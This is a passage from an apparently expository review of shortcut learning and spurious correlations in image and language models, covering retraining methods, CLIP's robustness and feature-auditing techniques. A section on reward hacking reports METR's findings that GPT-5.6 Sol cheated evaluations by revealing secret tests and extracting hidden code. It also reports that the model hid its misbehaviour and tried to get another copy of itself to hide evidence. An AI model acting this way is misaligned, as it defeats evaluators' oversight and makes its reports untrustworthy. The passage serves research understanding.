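The methods so far try to stop a network from learning the shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, let it learn the shortcut and correct the network afterwards. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. train the whole network with ERM on the skewed data;
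2. collect a small set in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label, for example equal numbers of cows and camels on each background;
3. freeze the features $\varphi$ and retrain only the last layer on that set.

If a team has only 25 photographs of cows on sand and 25 of camels on grass, it can take 25 from each of the four groups, for a total of 100. That is too few to train a whole network well, but it may be enough to train the last layer, which has far fewer parameters.

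Gourabathina and colleagues reran the method without group labels. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% with ERM to 89.0%. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 75.8%, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.1%.

A last layer can only take weighted sums of the features it receives. If a new last layer classifies waterbirds on land correctly using the old features, those features must already have contained information about the bird. The original errors then came largely from the old last layer, which gave that information too little weight after ERM training.

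In the same rerun, however, retraining the last layer barely changed the result on toxic comments (63.2% to 64.4%) and lowered it on pairs of sentences (66.4% to 63.8%). The Waterbirds network had also been pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognise birds there rather than from the skewed data. When Li and colleagues trained from scratch on Waterbirds, ERM scored 32.2% on the worst group and retraining the last layer scored 31.6%. That comparison doesn't settle the question, because they balanced the classes but not the backgrounds.

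Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured more directly what such a network uses. Each of their images joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. The photograph determined the label, and the digit was correlated with it. They replaced one half at a time with the same half of another image and recorded how much the output changed. The photograph's share of the total change was

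| Training | Share due to the photograph |
|---|---|
| ERM, digits unrelated to the label | 95.6% |
| ERM, digits correlated with the label | 69.9% |
| The same, last layer retrained | 81.6% |
| The same, with deep attention reweighting | 95.2% |

So ERM had learned to use the photograph, and retraining the last layer increased the photograph's influence but didn't remove much of the digit's. Chew and Wang attribute the digit's remaining influence to a standard step in image networks, which averages each feature over all positions in the image. If a feature responds both to a wheel in the photograph and to a stroke in the digit, the average mixes the two responses, and the last layer can only raise or lower them together. Their method uses a weighted average instead and learns from the image which positions to count. It still needs a small balanced set, and it relies on the shortcut being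 in a different place from the object, so it should help less with a coloured digit, where the two overlap.

### Methods that claim to need no group labels

Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network on data in which those examples appear more often. If the first network relies on grass to recognize cows, its mistakes will mostly be cows on sand and camels on grass, so JTT can find these examples without background labels. But Gourabathina and colleagues point out that JTT's developers used group labels to choose how long to train the first network and how often to repeat the examples it got wrong.

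Their own method, MARLA, starts from an ERM-trained network and a held-out fifth of the training data. It gives more weight to images whose true label the network gave a low probability. It then finds the few directions in feature space along which these images vary most, and learns a correction to the last layer in those directions only. The table compares both methods, with and without group labels for tuning. JTT's results with labels come from its original paper.

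| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | JTT, no labels | JTT, labels for tuning | MARLA, no labels | MARLA, labels for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% | 86.7% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% | 81.1% | 82.8% | 85.0% |
| Toxic comments | 63.2% | 51.0% | 69.3% | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 65.1% | 72.6% | 69.7% | 69.6% |

Without group labels for tuning, JTT loses most or all of its advantage, though part of the difference may come from the reimplementation. MARLA loses little when it replaces worst-group accuracy with worst-class accuracy, which requires only ordinary class labels.

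On Waterbirds, even this rule can use group information indirectly. Half of the waterbirds in the standard validation set are on land, so a network that looks only at the background gets half of them wrong, and its accuracy on that class reveals the shortcut. Tuning or retraining on that set therefore benefits from its balance, even without group labels. The same caution applies to the 89.0% for last-layer retraining. MARLA's results on CelebA and toxic comments are better evidence, because nobody arranged those sets this way. MARLA still needs the failures to appear in the held-out data, and it can't recover a feature that the network never learned.

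Li and colleagues avoid group labels by training generative classifiers. An ordinary classifier estimates $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of the label given the image, while a generative classifier estimates $p(x\mid y)$, how likely the image is for each label, and then applies Bayes' rule. For images, they use a diffusion model, which learns to remove added noise. To classify a photograph, the method adds noise, runs the model once with the label "waterbird" and once with "landbird", and picks the label that gives the smaller error in removing the noise. For text, the model starts from a marker for each class in turn, and the method picks the class under which the words are most probable.

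An ordinary network that recognizes cows by the grass around them soon has a loss near zero on most cow images, so those images hardly change its weights any more. A generative model has to model the whole image, and it can always improve how it models the animal.

Learning every feature would not help if the classifier still trusted the background too much. Suppose that a measure of shape has a mean of 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that the background is right 90% of the time. If the two are independent within each class, the log odds that an animal with shape score $s$ on the usual ground for cows is a cow are

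$$\frac{2s}{\sigma^2}+\ln 9$$

With $\sigma=0.15$, a typical cow's shape contributes 89 and the background only 2.2, so the background hardly matters. With $\sigma=0.6$, shape contributes 5.6, and the background can outweigh it when an animal's shape is unclear. An ordinary classifier could in principle learn the same rule. But in Li and colleagues' simulations with the smaller spread, a simple generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. With the larger spread, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both matched and shifted data.

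On real data, the method had the best shifted or worst-group accuracy on all five benchmarks tested. It scored 79.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 32.2% for ERM, and 90.8% at the new hospital in Camelyon17, compared with 78.3% for ERM. On toxic comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but accuracy on matched data fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

They used no knowledge of the shortcut in training or tuning, which makes this the clearest exception to the need for group labels. But they say that classifying an image with a diffusion model takes too much computation to be practical. They also trained every network from scratch to keep the comparison fair, whereas a team would normally use a pretrained one. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ERM network scored 60% in Sagawa and colleagues' standard training and 69% in Gourabathina and colleagues' study, which would cut the lead from 47 points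 to between 10 and 20. Medina and colleagues' pretrained ERM network scored only 24% on their altered version of the data, so the size of the advantage over pretrained networks is uncertain.

### What someone has to supply

Other work from 2026 still starts from a shortcut identified in advance. Medina and colleagues train a second network to recognise the background, and penalise the main network when both rely on the same parts of the image. The main network reached 87.5% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, slightly higher than group DRO in the same study, but the method needs background labels for training and worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop.

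The Waterbirds figures below come from different studies, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | What someone must supply | Worst group, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling of groups | Shortcut label on every training image | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | Shortcut label on every training image | 91.4% |
| IRM | Environments where the shortcut's reliability varies | 84.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | Small set where the shortcut doesn't predict the label | 89.0% |
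| JTT | Group labels for tuning | 86.7% |
| MARLA | Held-out data that include the failures | 90.1% |
| Generative classifier, from scratch | Class labels only | 79.4% |

Most of the strongest remedies therefore need someone to identify the shortcut first, so that they can label it, build a balanced dataset or tune the method. This is easy with Waterbirds because its designers created the shortcut deliberately. But a hospital wouldn't know to label X-rays for chest tubes until someone suspected that the network was using them.

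## Models pretrained on web-scale data, from 2021

A hospital that doesn't suspect its network relies on chest tubes needs a method that works without anyone identifying the shortcut. One candidate is training on more data. Besides cows on grass, the web has pictures of cows on beaches, in snow and on milk cartons. A network that relied on grass to recognize cows would get those pictures wrong during training, so enough variety might remove the problem.

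The first big test of this idea was CLIP, a model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the web and the text that came with them. One network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $g_I(x)$, and a second turns a text $t$ into a list $g_T(t)$ of the same length. Training pulls the two lists together when the text belongs to the image and pushes them apart when it doesn't. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with one caption per class and picks the closest:

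$$\hat y=\arg\max_k\ g_I(x)^\top g_T(\text{“a photo of a } k\text{”})$$

This is zero-shot classification, because CLIP hasn't trained on any of the benchmark's labelled examples.

### CLIP on the shifted ImageNet tests

Years of robustness research had achieved almost nothing on unmodified photographs, but CLIP did much better. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet makes five times as many mistakes on seven shifted test sets as on ImageNet's own test set. Zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets.

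Radford and colleagues then fitted a new last layer to CLIP's features, using ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%, a gain equal to roughly three years of the field's progress. Average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which repeats the original ImageNet procedure, but fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet and by 4.7 on ImageNet-R, a set of artworks and other renditions. The features hadn't changed, so the new last layer alone had removed most of CLIP's effective robustness. Radford and colleagues asked whether the extra accuracy came from spurious correlations in ImageNet, but had no confident answer.

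A zero-shot model can't have learned quirks found only in ImageNet, but according to the same paper, it can still use any spurious correlation that the web and the test set share.

CLIP also did badly on kinds of images that were rare in its training data. It classified only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a logistic regression on the raw pixels, and a search of the training data found almost no similar images. Radford and colleagues conclude that CLIP does little to fix brittle generalisation. They say the approach relies instead on the "naive assumption" that, with enough training data, no input will be unfamiliar.

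### Which ingredient mattered

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness: the amount of training data, its variety, the captions, the text prompts and the loss. (This is a different Fang from the one who worked on importance weighting.)

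Earlier work had already ruled out the amount of training data as the explanation for these models' robustness. Models trained on less of the same data stay on the same linear trend relating accuracy on matched test data to accuracy on shifted test data.

To test the effect of the captions, the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs that came from the website Flickr. They trained one network on the photographs with these captions and another on the same photographs with the ordinary class labels. Both networks followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

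They also tried the reverse, keeping varied images and removing nearly all the language. They first trained a network on 15 million Flickr photographs without any text, by having it match altered copies of the same photograph. They then taught it the classes using the 11% of photographs whose title or description contained exactly one class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions.

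The last two candidates had little effect. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses would have done the same. Contrastive losses like CLIP's gave almost no benefit when the training images came from ImageNet. Fang and colleagues therefore credit the variety of the training images. Captions help indirectly, because they let a team collect varied images without labeling them.

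The evidence that captions don't explain CLIP's robustness is weaker than the evidence that varied training data does. The models in the Flickr comparison had less than 40% accuracy on ImageNet, about half that of OpenAI's best model. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) cites research in which captions helped when the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

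Measuring effective robustness is also a problem here, because ImageNet isn't a matched test set for CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) notes that when researchers used the Flickr photographs as a second reference alongside ImageNet, no model was significantly more robust than the others, CLIP included. Part of CLIP's advantage therefore comes from training on something other than ImageNet.

### Are the test sets still out of distribution?

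ImageNet-Sketch, one of the shifted sets, consists of black-and-white sketches, which are unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet's photographs but common on the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for near copies of the test images. They found near copies of 3.1% of the sketches there, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

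To see how much such images mattered, they measured the similarity $s$ of two images by comparing their CLIP features. For each test sketch $t$, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and deleted every web image that was more similar still:

$$\text{delete } x \text{ if } s(t,x)>\max_{x'\in\text{ImageNet}} s(t,x')\ \text{ for any test sketch } t$$

This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images. A CLIP model retrained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet model with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs would have scored about 14%, so the deleted images accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similarity to the test set wasn't the main reason for CLIP's success.

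However, their rule deleted a sketch only if it closely resembled a test sketch. Millions of other drawings remained, and a network can learn general features of drawings from them. Several of the same researchers addressed this a year later in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 web images as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. At least 6.4% of the images in the earlier study's pruned data were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet.

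They then trained CLIP models on three sets of 57 million images and tested them on cleaned test sets:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when they were removed from its training data. As the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million photographs, its accuracy on most rendition tests stayed at around 40% of that of models trained on the same number of random web images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that this directly challenges their earlier conclusion, and that web-scale training creates only an "illusion" of generalisation.

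That claim is too strong for shifts between kinds of photograph. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of difficult photographs, the model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as models trained on the whole web collection. Training on varied web photographs seems to help with other photographs, but nobody removed the ones with odd poses or unusual rooms from the training data, so the same objection may apply. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

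These results fit the old support condition. Web data widen the support of the training distribution to include most of the tests researchers designed for ImageNet. The network is still unreliable outside that support, as with the handwritten digits. A hospital can't assume that the web contains X-rays like its own. Researchers have responded with new benchmarks such as *LAION-C* (2025), which is meant to be out-of-distribution for web-scale models.

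### Polar bears on grass

Training on more varied data doesn't remove spurious correlations, because polar bears mostly appear on snow in web photographs too. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal from animal photographs on the nature website iNaturalist. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran a CLIP model on the photographs. For each of 45 animals, they kept the backgrounds on which the model was most and least accurate, provided the accuracies differed by more than five percentage points. The model's accuracy on polar bears was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass, and on vultures it was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

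Researchers then ran the same test on other models. LAION-2B is a larger web collection than LAION-400M, with about two billion images, and DataComp is a web collection filtered for quality.

| Model | Training data | Easy background | Hard background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base size | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP, base size | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP, large | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
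| CLIP, large | DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Five times as much data reduced the drop for the base model by only about a point. A larger network and cleaner data reduced it much more. This is roughly what the theory of shortcuts would predict, because more data from the same source repeat the same correlations.

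Wang and colleagues also conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these correlations, but their evidence is weak. They chose the animals and backgrounds based on a CLIP model's errors, which puts CLIP at a disadvantage. The differences are also mostly small between models that do equally well on the easy backgrounds. The large CLIP model trained on LAION-2B is within a point of ResNet-50 on both halves of the test, and the DataComp model trails ConvNeXt-L by 1.6 points on the hard half. In a third pair, both models score 85.0% on the easy half, and CLIP trails by 4.4 points on the hard half. The safer conclusion is that CLIP's large advantage on the shifted ImageNet tests doesn't appear on this one.

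The paper also offers a theoretical reason. In a simplified, linear version of CLIP, each image has a reliable feature with mean $y$ and variance $\sigma^2$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for the two classes. It also has a background feature of strength $\mu$, which agrees with the class with probability $p$. When the background disagrees with the class, the model's error rate is at least about $1-\Phi(\kappa)$, where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function and

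$$\kappa \ \propto\ \sigma^2+2-2\mu p$$

The theorem assumes that $p$ is close to 1 and $\mu$ is at least $(\sigma^2+2)/2$. Under these assumptions, $\kappa$ is at most about zero, so the model misclassifies at least about half of the animals shown against the other background. Matching images to captions does not prevent this, because a caption that says "polar bear" is paired with the snow as well as the bear. In a further experiment with coloured backgrounds, fine-tuning CLIP with its own loss made it no more robust than ordinary fine-tuning did, even when the captions named the background colour.

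### Is the background really to blame?

CounterAnimal compares different photographs of different animals, so the hard half may be hard for reasons other than the background. A polar bear on grass may be further away, for example, or partly turned from the camera. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this with a method that separates the object from its background before classifying it. For two strong CLIP models, the drops of about 10% and 6% hardly changed, so the background can't be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the loss to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the frame, and confusion between similar species.

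A controlled change to the image is better evidence. In one example from *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), researchers added noise to photographs of loggerhead turtles, but only in the part of the background that a spurious feature responded to. Accuracy fell by 53.8 points from 84.6% for CLIP, by 73.8 points from 96.9% for ResNet-50, and by 30.8 points from 76.9% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. All three models were using the background. The example covers only one class, chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reliance is.

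*From What to How* (2025) searched more widely for internal components of CLIP that contributed more than expected to confident predictions. It lists over 220 failure cases. Some involve spurious visual correlations, on which CLIP did better than linear classifiers. CLIP did much worse where a word has two meanings, such as "crane" for a bird and a machine, or where the image contains writing. Larger versions of CLIP did better overall. Training on captions therefore reduced one kind of shortcut but introduced others that an ordinary classifier, which is not trained on text, has less opportunity to learn.

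Such faults matter more in a pretrained model than in an ordinary classifier, because other developers build on it. A team that fits a last layer to another group's features may have no access to the data used to train them. Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, found that shortcuts learned by models trained without labels carry over to the systems built on them. LLaVA 1.5, for example, joins CLIP's image network to a language model. In Wang and colleagues' test, where it chose among 20 labels, its accuracy was 40.1% on the easy backgrounds and 30.1% on the hard ones.

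The image models in Wang and colleagues' comparison date from 2023 or earlier. Larger networks and cleaner data reduced the drop, so the figures are probably a poor guide to the best systems of 2026, and they don't show whether the drop has disappeared.

### Language models outside their training data

Radford and colleagues wondered whether language models such as GPT would show the same gains as CLIP, but the evidence they had was mixed. One study had found that pretraining raised accuracy on shifted data in sentiment analysis, while another had found little sign of effective robustness in question answering.

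It is even harder to know what is unfamiliar to a language model, since these models train on a large share of what people have written. One solution is to train a small model from scratch on artificial data, so that researchers know exactly what the training data contains. Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their models succeeded on problems like those in training and failed as the problems became less similar. The researchers argue that the apparent reasoning is a product of the training distribution.

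The design supports clear conclusions about those models but much less clear ones about large models. Training a small network on only one family of puzzles puts little pressure on it to learn a general rule. The CLIP experiments with photographs and renditions suggest that broad training changes how much help a network needs with unfamiliar inputs. A collapse in a small model is therefore a reason to test large models on unfamiliar problems, but it can't replace those tests.

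### Reward hacking

Language models also take shortcuts on familiar inputs. Developers now train them on tasks such as writing software by scoring each attempt and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want. A model can therefore score well through reward hacking, for example by writing a program that passes every test by detecting the tests and returning the expected answers, rather than by working correctly.

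Let $r$ be the reward the developers intend and $\hat r$ the reward that the scorer gives. A model $f$ that hacks the reward has

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\hat r(x,f(x))]\ \text{high},\qquad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[r(x,f(x))]\ \text{low}$$

Both expressions use the same distribution $P$ but different rewards, whereas the earlier definition of a shortcut used one loss that took different values on two distributions. Reward hacking is a fault of the objective or the scorer, and it need not involve any shift in the inputs. The Tetris program that paused the game to avoid losing was playing the same game it had trained on.

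These two failures also need different remedies. Adding photographs of cows on sand to the training data helps a network that relies on grass to recognize cows. If a model exploits a flaw in its scorer, training it on more tasks with the same scorer rewards the same trick. A test set that uses that scorer also gives the trick full marks, whether or not the test tasks resemble the training tasks. Someone has to repair the scorer or check the work in another way.

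### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that show how much can depend on this. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains this as the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon isn't how long the model itself can run.

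METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as trying to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

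| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | |

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters, even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that take people 20 hours each. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 20 hours. Discarding the four attempts where it cheated leaves three successes out of six, which puts the horizon at exactly 20 hours.

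METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

The evaluation shows that GPT-5.6 Sol exploits scorers, but not what caused it to. Flawed scorers in training are a plausible cause, though METR didn't test for this. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often models cheat. Another limit, which METR discloses, is that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication.

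METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI's incidents included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide the evidence. METR was partly reassured because OpenAI had caught and shared such behaviour. It would worry more if a later model showed much less of it, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that an ordinary test before release can't show whether a model misbehaves less or just hides it better, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

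## Auditing which features a network uses

An ordinary test can't show a hospital whether its network relies on the lungs or on chest tubes. In the cow example, the matched test even favoured the wrong rule. The network's confidence also often fails to flag images that share the spurious cue. Most methods for removing a shortcut only work if someone already knows what it is, including six of the eleven earlier approaches that Dagaev and colleagues list. So someone has to find out which features the network uses.

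If a hospital has 1,000 recent X-rays of its own patients with reliable labels, it should test the network on them instead of auditing it. The result would be accurate to within two or three percentage points and would count every kind of error, including those unrelated to a shortcut. But many hospitals don't have the labels, and the result only covers patients like those in the sample. If the hospital's archive consists of treated patients, a network that relies on chest tubes will pass this test too. The hospital also won't know what to fix if the score is low.

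### Present, used or harmful

It is easy to confuse three different findings about a feature:

| Finding | How to check it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is present | Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read it from the network's internal numbers $\varphi(x)$ | A probe can tell which X-rays show a chest tube |
| The network uses it | Change only that feature and compare the outputs | Erasing the tube lowers the score for "collapsed lung" |
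| Its use is harmful | Measure accuracy in groups where the feature misleads | The network misses untreated patients |

A network can contain a feature without using it much. The Waterbirds network used its information about the birds too little until researchers retrained the last layer. A network can also use a feature harmlessly, as with the grass in photographs from a farmer's fixed cameras. An audit that only probes for features therefore shows very little about the network's mistakes.

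### A first check with a weaker network

Before looking inside a network, a team can check whether a much simpler one does nearly as well. When Dagaev and colleagues tried this on the coloured digits that had misled their large network, a classifier with no hidden layers scored only 2.9 percentage points lower on the coloured test images. They argue that a hard problem is unlikely to have such an easy solution, so a small gap is a reason to suspect a shortcut.

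The check can mislead in both directions. A simple model can do well just because the task is easy, as with ordinary handwritten digits, where a logistic regression on raw pixels beat CLIP. The check can also miss a real problem. On a set of photographs with artificial textures that gave away the class, the simple network scored 70.1% and the large one 88.0%. Without those textures they scored 8.5% and 41.4%, so the large network clearly depended on them, but a team that saw only the first gap of 18 points might not have worried.

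A weak network can also help find the images that contain the shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues added a small coloured line to 30% of the images in pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The weak network's confidence in the right label could be used to separate images with the line from the rest with 91.5% accuracy. Using the large network's confidence gave 70.0% accuracy, the same as assuming that no image had the line. However, the researchers fitted this sorting rule using labels for which images had the line, and a real auditor wouldn't have those labels.

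### Clustering explanation maps

The next step is to propose features that the network might be using. A common tool is the explanation map, or heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation, one way to compute it, starts with the score of the predicted class and passes it back through the network. If $R_j$ is the part of the score assigned to unit $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ in the layer below contributed to unit $j$, then unit $i$ receives

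$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Suppose a network gives "cow" a score of 8, with 6 coming from a unit that responds to grass and 2 from a unit that responds to horns. The method assigns those amounts to the two units, then divides each unit's amount among the units that feed into it. It repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels, whose values also add up to 8.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied this to a deep network and a Fisher-vector classifier, which isn't a neural network, both trained on PASCAL VOC photographs. Both did very well on horses. The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Researchers had used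 the collection for years without noticing these tags.

Looking at thousands of maps by hand takes too long, so the same paper introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups them:

1. compute a map for every image of a class;
2. shrink the maps to the same small size;
3. group similar maps by spectral clustering;
4. show a person the groups that stand out.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the third step in detail. The similarity of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ can be

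$$s_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

These numbers form a matrix $S$. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of its row sums. If the maps fell into four groups with no similarity between groups, the matrix $L=I-D^{-1}S$ would have exactly four eigenvalues equal to zero. Real groups overlap slightly, so the first four eigenvalues are close to zero, and a jump before the fifth suggests that there are four groups.

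For the Fisher-vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures. In one group, the maps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another, they highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, they highlighted the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

The deep network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Using SpRAy, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the network partly recognised aeroplanes by this padding, which they had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

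A heatmap shows only where the evidence is, and the intended feature and the shortcut may be in the same place. One of the tasks in Delzer and Bender's study is to tell whether an ovarian follicle is growing, which depends on its layers of cells. Growing follicles are usually also larger, so a map that highlights the whole follicle doesn't show whether the network uses the layers or the size. Delzer and Bender note that clustering maps from the network's deeper layers can sometimes separate features that overlap in the image.

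### Reviewing features and comparing environments

Another approach is to ask people what the network's internal features respond to. For *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi picked the neurons that mattered most for each class and showed reviewers the five images that activated each neuron most strongly, with the relevant region highlighted. The reviewers decided whether that region was part of the object or only tended to appear with it, as fingers do in pictures of sticking plasters. The neuron's activations could then mark the same feature in many more images, so people didn't have to review each one.

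Neuhaus and colleagues extended this kind of review in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023). After people picked out suspicious features, the researchers collected photographs that showed the feature without the object. Many classifiers labeled photographs of feeders with no hummingbirds as "hummingbird", so the feeder alone was enough to cause the error. Such errors are much stronger evidence that a classifier relies on a feature than a reviewer's impression of five pictures.

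A reviewer can learn more by comparing a neuron's responses on two data sets. Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023), in *Deephys*, trained a network on digits with a different colour for each class, then swapped the colours between classes. One neuron had responded most to green zeros. After the swap it responded to a different digit, at 91% of its earlier strength, so it was tuned to colour. A neuron tuned to the shape of a five reached 71%.

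The percentage alone doesn't distinguish good features from bad ones. In an ImageNet network, a neuron for old buildings also kept 87% of its strength when sketches replaced the photographs, which is desirable. Someone has to look at the images to tell good features from bad, though Sarkar and colleagues found that the images for some neurons had nothing obvious in common. A team that builds on another group's pretrained model should review that model's features as well, because shortcuts learned without labels carry over to the new model.

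If the inputs are named variables, such as age and blood pressure, part of this search can be automatic. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, compare a trained model's sensitivity across at least three environments, such as hospitals. One of them serves as the reference. For each other hospital $e$, the method replaces variable $j$ with values drawn from the reference hospital, leaves everything else alone and records the average change in output, $c_j(e)$. The normalised sensitivity ratio is then

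$$\mathrm{NSR}_j=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_e[c_j(e)]}{\big(\mathrm{Mean}_e[c_j(e)]\big)^2}$$

Suppose a model predicts which patients will return to hospital. Replacing blood pressure changes the prediction by 4 points at each of three hospitals, so the variance is zero, and so is the ratio of the variance to the squared mean. Replacing the reading from a machine that each hospital calibrates differently changes the prediction by 2, 4 and 6 points. The sample variance is 4 and the mean is 4, so the ratio is 4/16, or 0.25. The method would flag the machine's reading as spurious.

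For a linear model, halving the weight on that reading gives changes of 1, 2 and 3 points, and the ratio is still 0.25. Vlontzos and colleagues present this as a strength, because the method can find a spurious variable that the model uses only slightly. But the ratio therefore doesn't measure how much the model relies on the variable. An auditor has to look at the average change to find that out.

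The paper describes several cases where the method fails. If one hospital's machine reads a unit too high and another's a unit too low, both are equally far from the reference, so the ratio is zero. When shifts are small, halving them divides the ratio by about sixteen. If one hospital has older patients, the method may flag age as spurious even though age affects the outcome. On records of bicycle hire, the method recovered six of the eight variables treated as causal in the paper. It is therefore useful for finding possibly spurious variables in a table of measurements, but for photographs someone must first define the variables.

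### Changing one feature

To test whether a classifier uses a suspected feature, an auditor changes that feature and leaves everything else alone. Removing the feature tests whether the classifier needs it, and adding it tests whether it is enough to change the answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues did both. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's decision but hardly affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

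Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned the second test into a score. They take images without the suspicious signal that the network doesn't already assign to class $j$, the class that went with the signal in training. Then they add the signal:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\big[f(x\text{ with the signal})=j\ \big|\ f(x)\neq j\big]$$

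A network counted as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and signal tested. A real network may well fall in between.

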